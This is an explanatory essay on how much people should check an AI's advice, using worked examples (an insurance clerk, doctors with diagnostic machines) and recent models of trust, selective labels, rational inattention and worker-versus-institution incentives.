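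Experiencing errors also seems to matter more than being told an error rate. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a 2008 study in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. He also argues that checking teaches people to judge evidence for themselves, a benefit that the threshold leaves out, though so far he has tested this only in simulations. If he is right, a trainee should check more than the immediate consequences of an error would justify.

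### When the AI has to decide whether to check

Language models increasingly have to decide whether to trust people or other AI systems. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models tasks that specified every probability and cost, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. In 32 scenarios, a model could pay to test a partner's work, but no test was worth its price. The models bought 108 of a possible 224 tests, and 61 of the tests they bought would have been useless even if free.

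In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected later losses by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of the benchmark's 324 scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 bought that test but skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying.

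## How much should one check an AI whose error rate is unknown?

The insurance clerk knew how often the AI was wrong, but a new AI's error rate may be unknown. Checking a claim can then catch an error in that claim and also give evidence about how reliable the AI is, which helps the clerk decide whether to check later claims. Comparing each claim's chance of error with the checking threshold accounts only for the first benefit.

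### Ten trial checks

Suppose the clerk has 100 claims to process with a new AI. As before, an uncaught error costs \$100, and a \$4 check catches 80% of errors. There is a 90% chance that the AI is wrong on 2% of claims and a 10% chance that it is wrong on 20%. The expected error rate is 3.8%, which is below the 5% threshold, so by the rule for single claims, the clerk should never check.

| Plan | Cost if the AI errs on 2% | Cost if it errs on 20% | Expected cost | Extra cost of not knowing the rate |
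|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the rate and act on it | \$200 | \$800 | \$260 | – |
| Never check | \$200 | \$2,000 | \$380 | \$120 |
| Always check | \$440 | \$800 | \$476 | \$216 |
| Check ten, then decide | \$256 | \$989 | \$329 | \$69 |

In the last plan, the clerk checks the first ten claims, then checks the other 90 only if at least one of the ten has an error. On average, the ten checks cost \$40 and prevent \$30.40 of losses, so they lose \$9.60 on those ten claims. But they save about \$60 on the other 90 by showing which AI the clerk probably has.

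The worse AI passes the trial 17% of the time, and the better one fails it 15% of the time. The clerk could improve on the plan by going back to not checking if a long run of checks after the first error found no more errors.

A check is worth more when its result can guide decisions about more later claims. With these numbers, a single check is worth making only if at least seven more claims will follow.

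*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* proves that treating each case separately is optimal if checks affect neither future errors nor what one observes later. The clerk's checks don't meet the second condition, because they are the only source of evidence about the AI. A clerk who follows the single-claim rule checks nothing, so after ten thousand claims the clerk still thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is the worse one.

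### Learning only from the cases one acts on

In many jobs, people find out whether the AI was right only if they act. A doctor who performs a biopsy learns whether the patient had the disease, but a doctor who sends the patient home may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this situation mathematically and shows that the doctor can stay wrong or undecided about a machine however many patients they see.

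The machine in the model is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor doesn't know which. The doctor knows their own accuracy, the accuracy each type of machine would have, and how common the disease is. For each patient, the doctor combines their own opinion with the machine's and performs a biopsy if the disease is likely enough. The doctor updates their belief about the machine only after a biopsy, but never orders one just to test the machine.

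Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. The better machine would flag 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, the worse machine would flag 70% and 30%, and the doctor alone would flag 80% and 20%. The machine is in fact the better one, and the doctor follows it. Out of 100 patients, it flags 9 of the 10 who are sick and 9 of the 90 who are healthy.

Each correct flag multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 90/70, and each false alarm multiplies them by 10/30. Together, the 18 biopsies would cut the odds by a factor of about 2,000, even though the machine performed exactly as the better machine should. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from the 81 healthy patients it cleared, but the doctor never confirms that they were healthy.

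Long before the 18th biopsy, the doctor would return to their own judgment. They would then biopsy the patients they themselves suspect, including some the machine had cleared. These results favour the better machine, so the doctor regains confidence in it and starts following it again, until the false alarms lower that confidence. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

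Whether it does depends on how common the disease is. Write $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_W$ for the shares of sick patients that the better and worse machines flag, and $f_B$ and $f_W$ for the shares of healthy patients. The two critical rates are

$$p_B = \frac{f_B \ln(f_W/f_B)}{f_B \ln(f_W/f_B) + \alpha_B \ln(\alpha_B/\alpha_W)}, \qquad p_W = \frac{f_W \ln(f_W/f_B)}{f_W \ln(f_W/f_B) + \alpha_W \ln(\alpha_B/\alpha_W)}.$$

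In the example they are 33% and 65%. If a doctor who knew the machine's type would side with the better machine in every disagreement and never with the worse one, the long-run results are:

| Share of patients with the disease | Machine is better | Machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | Doctor never makes up their mind | Doctor learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | Doctor learns the truth | Doctor learns the truth |
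| Above 65% | Doctor learns the truth | Doctor may settle on "better" |

The error in the bottom row happens because doctors don't find out about the cases the machine misses. If 80 out of 100 patients are sick, the worse machine flags 56 of them and only 6 healthy ones. A doctor who follows it sees that most of its flags are correct, but doesn't find out about the 24 sick patients it missed.

Frequent overruling therefore doesn't have to come from a dislike of machines, as ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out in its account of the study. Mistrust can even help the doctor reject a worse machine. In a version of the model where the doctor overweights the machine's errors, doing so strongly enough guarantees that the doctor eventually rejects a worse machine, but it can also make the doctor permanently reject a better one.

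### Was the information missing?

The doctor in this model could have learned from the same records which machine was in use. The better machine flags 18 patients in 100 and the worse one would flag 34, so the 82 unflagged patients are also evidence. Each unflagged patient multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 82/66. The 18 biopsies alone lower those odds 2,000-fold, but the biopsies and the unflagged patients together raise them about 26,000-fold.

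De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in an appendix that a doctor who also uses Bayes' rule to update on the unverified cases always ends up with the right belief. A doctor who learns only from verified cases is therefore ignoring evidence, which is a form of updating loss. But to use that evidence, the doctor must know how common the disease is and how often each type of machine would flag a patient. A hospital with a new AI may know neither, which makes the number of flags much harder to interpret.

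People can learn a good deal about when to trust an AI if they get feedback on every case. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer each time. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants still did poorly in the later trials. An ideal observer who knew from the start how confidence related to accuracy could reach 97%, but a rational learner without that knowledge would also have made mistakes in the early trials.

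### Errors found late, or never

Checks are less useful as a test when their results arrive late. If the clerk accepts another 50 claims before seeing the results of the ten trial checks, those results can improve only the last 40 decisions. The extra cost of not knowing the rate then rises from about \$70 to \$103, still below the \$120 for never checking. If the results arrive after the last claim, the trial has no value for this batch.

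Some errors are never discovered, and the ones that are may not be typical. People often complain when an insurer wrongly refuses their claims, but rarely when it overpays them. A clerk who judges the AI by complaints could conclude that it is too harsh even if most of its errors are overpayments.

Researchers who train and test AI systems have the same problem, which they call *selective labels*, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone knows. Medical researchers have long called it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, and cites later work showing that testing an AI only on patients with known outcomes can badly misstate how well it would do on all patients.

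*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard statistical corrections for missing outcomes often fail, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, no tested patient is comparable. The paper suggests using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which seems reasonable only where the experts are consistently right.

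The clerk also has to know how good the checks are. A clerk who finds errors in 8% of checked claims and believes the checks catch 80% of errors will put the AI's error rate at 10%. If the checks actually catch only 40%, the true rate is 20%. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that also learns how accurate the checks are. The algorithm chooses among several checks that differ in price and accuracy, and sometimes pays for a definitive answer. It always has the price of each check, but it can tell whether a check was right only when it has paid for that answer.

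### Checking the doubtful cases

Checking the most doubtful claims first is sensible, but it can make the AI seem less accurate than it is. In the earlier example, 28% of low-confidence decisions and 4% of high-confidence ones were wrong, for an average of 10%. A clerk who checks only the low-confidence claims and generalises from them will think the AI is wrong 28% of the time. The clerk also cannot tell if the error rate on high-confidence claims rises from 4% to 10%, at which point those claims would be worth checking too.

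A few random checks solve both problems if the clerk weights the results correctly. Suppose that out of 2,000 claims, the clerk checks all 500 low-confidence ones and a random 75 of the 1,500 high-confidence ones. On average they find 112 errors in the first group and 2.4 in the second. Each error in the second group represents 20, because the clerk checked one claim in 20:

$$\frac{112 + 20 \times 2.4}{0.8 \times 2000} = 10\%.$$

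Pooling all 575 checks without weights would have given an estimate of about 25%. The random checks cost \$60 more than they save in caught errors. They also leave the weighted estimate imprecise, because each error among the 75 random checks moves it by 1.25 percentage points. The algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues makes occasional extra checks for a similar reason.

### When the model changes without notice

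A good record goes out of date if the provider can change the model. Suppose the clerk's ten trial checks are all clean, so the chance that the AI is the worse one falls from 10% to about 2%. Suppose also that with each later claim there is a 1% chance that an update has turned a good AI into one that is wrong 20% of the time. After 16 unchecked claims, the chance that the clerk has the worse AI is about 17%. The average error rate is then back above 5%, which is high enough to justify a check even under the single-claim rule.

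A person who keeps accepting every recommendation because the AI did well last month may therefore be making a mistake, even if they have seen no sign of a problem. The old evidence loses its value faster when such changes happen more often, but users can rarely observe how often they happen.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models a similar change, in which one of the tools used for checking deteriorates without notice. At each step, its simulated controller may receive a warning signal, which appears 2% of the time when the tool is healthy. After the change, the controller takes about five steps to become 90% sure that something is wrong if the signal appears 30% of the time, and usually one step if it appears 99% of the time. But the controller can receive this signal without checking anything, and the clerk has no such signal.

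### A simulated workforce

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who each face 100 tasks. A user can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify that answer. Verifying reveals whether the answer was right. Accepting it unverified also changes the user's belief about the AI's quality, but by less and in an optimistic direction, because bad answers tend to look better than they are. The AI's quality never changes. Users usually pick whatever looks best for the current task, ignoring what they could learn from checking.

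In Biswas's model, users with a poor AI and hard tasks verify its answers 29% of the time. Biswas then lets users see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and assumes this makes them more inclined to do the same. When this influence is set to its strongest, verification falls to 0.2%, so almost nobody learns whether the answers are correct. At a weaker setting, users verify 4% of answers. Making checks much easier raises that share only to 12%, while making colleagues' checks visible raises it to nearly 100% if users care enough about what others do.

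These results follow from assumptions about how people influence one another, which Biswas didn't estimate from data. The reported losses are also puzzling. With a good AI and hard tasks, users' accuracy is 0.84, but they reportedly lose 0.44 compared with an "oracle" that always picks the best option. Better answers could recover at most 0.16 of that, so the other 0.28 would have to come from lower costs.

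### Judging someone who is still learning

The oracle knows how good the AI is, so part of any user's loss relative to it comes from not knowing this. With 100 claims, for example, an agent who knows the error rate expects to pay \$260, while the clerk who runs the ten-check trial expects to pay \$329. Hardly any of the difference is due to poor reasoning, because the best plan of this type, with eight or nine trial checks, would save the clerk less than a dollar. A fair benchmark is therefore a rational learner who starts with the same beliefs as the person and gets the same feedback.

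Starting beliefs can completely change the right policy. A clerk who thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI is the worse one should check none of the 100 claims, because even the first check costs more than the evidence could save. At 10%, a short trial is worthwhile. At 30%, the average error rate is 7.4%, which is high enough that the clerk should start by checking even if they ignore what they could learn about the AI. Researchers who see only how often each clerk checks can't tell which clerk is making a mistake.

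The amount of evidence behind a belief also matters. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to estimate an AI's accuracy as they used it for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as a Bayesian benchmark. Two people might both start with an estimate of 70%, one with the equivalent of 10 past observations and the other with 40. If they see the AI get 5 out of 10 answers right, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 66%. A researcher who assumed that both had 10 would wrongly conclude that the second had updated too little.

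Biswas and colleagues also found that a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. They treat this as irrational because a rational user would start afresh, but that standard seems too strict. If an AI that is good at grammar is also more likely to be good at planning trips, a rational user should carry over some of what they learned. How much they should carry over depends on how closely the two abilities are related across the AI systems they might be using.

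The benchmark must also account for how the person got their past feedback. Trattner notes that people who have always found an assistant to be right can sensibly copy its answers. That is reasonable for someone who checked 200 answers and found no errors. Someone who accepted 200 answers without checking may also never have seen an error, but they have much weaker evidence that the assistant is reliable.

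Finally, researchers have to decide whose future decisions count. A clerk with five claims left has no reason to run a trial for their own benefit, but the insurer may have thousands more claims and other clerks who could use the result.

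## Can rational checking still lead to worse decisions?

If AI advice makes further checking less worthwhile, a rational person may check less and make worse decisions than they would without the advice, yet still be better off overall.

This happens in the umbrella example. Without a forecast, the walker looks at the rain radar every day. With the forecast, they look only after it predicts rain, so their net payoff rises from −15 to −12 but their gross payoff falls from 0 to −6.

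The walker both saves the effort and gets wet, so they have no grounds for complaint. When a doctor investigates less because of an AI, the doctor saves effort but the patients suffer the consequences of any mistakes.

### Choosing how much to learn

The radar has a fixed price and reveals everything, but in many investigations people can choose how much to find out. Economists model this choice with *rational inattention*, a theory that goes back to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. Hullman and colleagues explain that the agent maximises the expected payoff minus a cognitive cost that depends on how much uncertainty the agent removes.

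The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_\omega p(\omega)\ln p(\omega).$$

With two states, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.50 if one has a probability of 80%, and 0 if the agent is certain. The model deducts $\lambda$ times the expected fall in entropy from the agent's utility, where $\lambda$ reflects how hard it is to pay attention and is higher for someone who is tired or rushed. Moving from even odds to 80% confidence lowers entropy by 0.19, and moving from there to certainty lowers it by another 0.50. Because the deduction for the second move is so much larger, the agent stops before reaching certainty.

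*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2020) applies this theory to a person who sees a machine's prediction and then decides how much further to investigate. In its model, which has two states and two actions, the prediction never lowers overall accuracy. But it can make one type of error more common, and it can lead people to put in more effort even if the machine is highly accurate. The extra effort occurs when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

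An invented example shows how all of this can happen together. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The formula in the proofs by Boyacı and colleagues implies that a doctor who investigates will stop on reaching a confidence of

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}},$$

whatever they believed at the start. A doctor who is already more confident than that doesn't investigate. Take a hurried doctor who stops at 80% and an unhurried one who stops at 95%. Of 100 patients, 15 are sick, and a machine correctly clears 70 of the 85 healthy ones. That leaves 30 patients, half of them sick.

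| Per 100 patients | Hurried, no machine | Hurried, with machine | Unhurried, no machine | Unhurried, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 85 | 94 | 95 | 98.5 |
| Missed disease | 15 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| False alarms | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Cost of effort, in points | 0 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

Without the machine, the hurried doctor is 85% sure that each patient is healthy, so they investigate nobody. Once the machine has cleared most of the healthy patients, the remaining 30 are worth investigating. The doctor then works harder, finds most of the cases of disease and raises some false alarms for the first time. The unhurried doctor investigates everyone without the machine, so using it saves them effort.

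### Advice that stops a useful investigation

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) examine how far the result about accuracy extends. They prove that with two states and any actions and payoffs, AI advice never lowers a rational agent's expected gross payoff. The proof covers every cost that equals the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy.

The hurried doctor shows why. Their accuracy is 80% when the initial estimated chance of disease is between 20% and 80%, and it rises towards 100% on either side of that range. Advice raises this initial estimate for some patients and lowers it for others, but leaves the average unchanged. Because accuracy is flat in the middle and rises at both ends, spreading the estimates apart can't lower the doctor's average accuracy.

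The guarantee fails with three states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Of every 100 patients, 10 are severe cases, 30 are mild cases, and 60 would be harmed by treatment. Treating a patient earns 3 points in a severe case and 1 point in a mild case, but loses 3 points if the treatment is harmful. Leaving a patient untreated earns 0, and the price of attention is 1.

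The AI identifies the severe cases perfectly but can't distinguish the other two groups.

| Per 100 patients | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases treated (of 10) | 8.6 | 10 |
| Mild cases treated (of 30) | 13.3 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment (of 60) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gross payoff | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| Cost of investigating | 24.4 | 0 |
| Net payoff | 12.0 | 30.0 |

With the AI, the doctor treats the severe cases and stops investigating the rest. The net payoff more than doubles, but the gross payoff falls by 17.6%, because 13 mild cases no longer get a treatment that would have helped them.

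The doctor stops because sorting the other 90 patients perfectly would gain 30 points but lose 57 to the investigation, and sorting them less thoroughly wouldn't produce a net gain either. Before the AI was introduced, looking for severe cases made the investigation worthwhile, and the doctor also found many of the mild ones in the process.

All of the AI's messages in this example are true, so the doctor never follows wrong advice. A study that measured only outcome-based over-reliance would find none.

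### How reassuring is the two-state guarantee?

The umbrella problem also has only two states, yet the forecast lowered the gross payoff there. The theorem doesn't cover it because the radar has a fixed price and offers no partial readings. Under rational inattention with two states, an agent who investigates stops at the same levels of confidence whatever the starting point. Without the forecast, the walker would have looked at the radar and become certain. After a "dry" forecast, the radar is no longer worth its price, so the walker skips it and still has a 10% chance of getting wet.

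The insurance clerk also faced only two states, a right or a wrong decision, and more errors got through with the confidence labels because checking every claim was no longer worthwhile. Ordering a blood test or phoning a claimant is more like buying a radar reading than adjusting attention in small amounts. The two-state guarantee therefore gives little assurance for jobs where people check things this way.

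Chen and colleagues also study classification, where the agent must name the right category and the cost depends on entropy. Advice never lowers the gross payoff if all categories are equally important or if there are only three, but it can if there are four that differ in importance.

In one example, a correct answer earns 30 points if the case belongs to one of three urgent categories and 5 if it is routine. Without advice, the agent always names one of the urgent categories and puts some effort into telling them apart. In 80% of cases, the AI's message raises the chance of "routine" from 62% to 70%. The agent then mostly answers "routine" and pays less attention to the urgent categories. This shows that harm is possible, though the gross payoff falls by only 0.6%.

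More informative advice doesn't always raise the gross payoff. In another example with three states, the gross payoff is 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with a hint that removes about a fifth of the uncertainty, and 5.72 when the AI reveals the state. The hint discourages investigation but doesn't provide enough information to replace it. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers the gross payoff, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the payoff and then raises it.

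If entropy is used to measure the effort of checking, advice never lowers the net payoff. With a different measure of uncertainty, Chen and colleagues construct a treatment problem where advice lowers the gross payoff from 1.11 to 0.86 and the net payoff from 0.63 to 0.50. Free advice can leave a rational agent worse off here because the effort of an investigation depends on what the agent already believes. The investigation that was best without the AI takes more effort after its advice, so the agent can't carry on as before with the same effort. It's hard to see why the same tests would become harder after advice, so this may be a quirk of the effort formula.

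### When the worker gains and the institution loses

In Chen and colleagues' model, the same agent makes the effort and receives the payoff. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker chooses whether to use the AI and how carefully to check it, but the institution has its own payoffs.

In the default example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. Doing the task by hand takes effort worth $5(1-\beta)$ points to the worker, where $\beta$ is the worker's *execution efficiency*. The institution bears the equivalent of 30% of that effort, for example through higher pay. The AI costs nothing to run.

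A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 spends 2.5 points of effort on each task done by hand. Handing the task to the AI unchecked saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The changes in payoff are

$$\text{worker: } 2.5 - 0.1 \times 14 = 1.1, \qquad \text{institution: } 0.3 \times 2.5 - 0.1 \times 26 = -1.85.$$

Whether the worker checks depends on their *checking ability*, $\alpha$. Checking effort $s$ can range from 0 to 1, and the worker loses $s$ points for it. Checking catches a share $1 - 1/(1+2\alpha s)$ of the AI's errors. Catching all of them would be worth 2.8 points to this worker, because 35% of the AI's outputs are wrong and redoing a wrong one is worth 8 points on average, after subtracting the effort of redoing it.

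A worker with a checking ability of 0.1 doesn't check at all, because the first bit of effort earns only 0.56 points for every point spent. With an ability of 1, it earns 5.6 points for every point spent, so the worker checks until further effort would earn only as many points as it uses, which happens at an effort of 0.68.

| | By hand | Ability 0.1, uses the AI unchecked | Ability 1, checks the AI |
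|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Institution's payoff | 6.75 | 4.90 | 8.48 |

The AI makes both workers better off, but the institution loses 1.85 from the first and gains about 1.7 from the second. Workers of this efficiency start checking once their ability passes 0.18, but the institution gains only if their ability passes about 0.37. Workers between these two levels check as much as is worthwhile for them, which is too little to make up for the AI's extra errors.

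In the model, a small difference between workers can lead to a large loss for the institution. When checking ability is low, a worker whose efficiency is just above 0.72 does everything by hand, while one just below it hands everything to the AI unchecked. The institution gets about 2.2 fewer points per task from the second worker, a drop of nearly a third. Huang and colleagues show that a penalty for relying heavily on the AI makes this change more gradual, because some workers then hand over only part of their tasks, but the institution can still lose.

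### Whose payoffs should the benchmark use?

The worker who hands everything over unchecked follows the benchmark exactly if it uses their own payoffs, but relies on the AI far too much if it uses the institution's. A third option is to keep the institution's stakes but count the worker's effort in full. Handing over the task then saves 2.5 and loses 2.6, a net loss of only 0.1.

One argument for counting the person's own effort is that a benchmark that ignored it would require the insurance clerk to check every claim, however safe, and a doctor to spend an hour on a patient while others waited. It would also exaggerate how well people do without AI. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) warns that treating information as given, when people had to acquire it, can overstate how much they benefit from it. In the treatment example, the unaided doctor's gross payoff of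 36.4 looks better than 30, but it took 24.4 points of effort.

However, the effort that the doctor saves does not help the people affected by the decision, such as the 13 patients with mild cases who go untreated. Chen and colleagues use the gross payoff partly because the effort often falls only on the decision-maker and others can't easily observe it. If a benchmark counts effort that researchers can't measure, they can excuse almost any neglect by assuming that attention would have taken too much effort. A hospital that understaffs its wards also increases the effort required.

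To judge whether a person reasoned badly, researchers should use that person's own payoffs and effort, just as they should score participants by the rule that determined their pay. Those measures are unsuitable for deciding whether a hospital should introduce the AI, because that decision has to include the effects on patients as well as the staff's effort. Reporting the gross payoff and the effort separately would let readers answer either question.

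### Remedies that can backfire

Making investigation easier is the safest remedy in Chen and colleagues' model. If the doctor already has the AI's advice, reducing the effort needed per unit of information can't lower the gross payoff, because the doctor never gathers less information as a result. But a small reduction may have no effect. In the treatment example, the effort per unit has to fall by about 7% before the doctor investigates any of the non-severe cases again. A 20% reduction raises the gross payoff to 36.2, still slightly below what the doctor achieved without the AI before the reduction.

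Making the AI's advice easier to understand can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues add a stage where the agent can spend effort interpreting the AI's message before investigating. In one example, the gross payoff is 3.71 when interpretation is so difficult that the agent ignores the message, and 3.47 when it is effortless. The payoff is lowest, about 3.45, at an intermediate difficulty, where the agent understands just enough of the message to stop investigating.

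Simplifying the advice involves a similar risk. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares an AI that reports plain probabilities with one whose training already takes the payoffs into account. The second AI gives less information but takes less attention to use, so it can be better for people with limited attention. It may also discourage them from looking for more information, and whoever trains it has to decide whose payoffs to use.

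In Huang and colleagues' model, several sensible measures can leave the institution worse off. They report that a better AI and a bonus for success each help with some workers and hurt with others. The table applies their formulas to particular workers:

| Measure | Worker | Response | Tasks that succeed | Change for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at 70% of tasks instead of 65% | Efficiency 0.8, checking ability 0.1 | Stops working by hand, uses the AI unchecked | 75% → 70% | −1.0 |
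| Training raises checking ability from 0.34 to 0.36 | Efficiency 0.8 | Stops working by hand, checks the AI | 75% → 74.3% | −0.15 |
| Pay of 0.2 points per unit of checking effort | Efficiency 0.8, checking ability 0.3 | Stops working by hand, checks the AI | 75% → 74.6% | −0.32 |
| Bonus of 1 point per success | Efficiency 0.5, checking ability 0.1 | Still uses the AI unchecked | 65% → 65% | −0.65 |

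In the first three rows, the measure makes the AI attractive to workers who were doing better without it. These workers were already close to switching, and the losses from training and from paying for checks are small. If training raised their ability slightly more, to about 0.39, the institution would start to gain. Huang and colleagues find that paying for checking effort narrows the range of workers with whom the institution loses, though it can backfire for some.

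The bonus fails because it is too small to change what the worker does. Getting the worker to go back to working by hand would take a bonus of about 11 points per success, which is more than the institution could afford.

The model represents liability as a higher loss for the worker when a task fails. For the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a checking ability of 0.1, the loss has to rise from 6 points to about 17 before they go back to working by hand. At that level, the job has negative value for them, so the institution would have to pay at least 0.8 points more per task to keep them. It could pay that and still gain, because manual work is worth 1.85 points more to it than unchecked use of the AI.

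This assumes that workers are liable for every failure, whatever caused it. If they were liable only after overruling the AI, accepting its output would become the safe choice and liability would discourage checking.

### What has anyone observed?

These results follow from assumptions about rational agents, and neither paper tests whether doctors or office workers behave this way. The examples use chosen numbers to show that a loss is possible, so they don't measure how common such losses are.

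As an illustration, Huang and colleagues apply their model to one radiologist from a public dataset. Over 38 cases, the radiologist got all 14 findings right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with an AI's help, while the average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds to 116.8. The model would predict faster, less accurate work from someone who checks poorly, but the difference in accuracy comes from just two cases. Huang and colleagues also estimated the radiologist's payoffs by assuming that the checking was optimal, so the exercise can't show whether it was. With those estimates, the model implies that the radiologist would have preferred not to use the AI at all, but the study's AI condition didn't offer that choice.

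In the larger radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists took slightly longer on average when they saw the AI's predictions, so there is no sign that they reduced their effort overall. But they could only spend that effort on what was already on the screen. In the treatment example, the harm comes from investigations that a doctor never starts, such as a further test or a search through old records.

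Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record these activities alongside final decisions when they introduce an AI. If a hospital gave doctors the AI's advice for a random half of their patients, it could see whether they ordered fewer tests for that half and whether those patients did worse. To tell whether the doctors were cutting back rationally or trusting the AI too much, it would also need to know how much time and effort each test took them.
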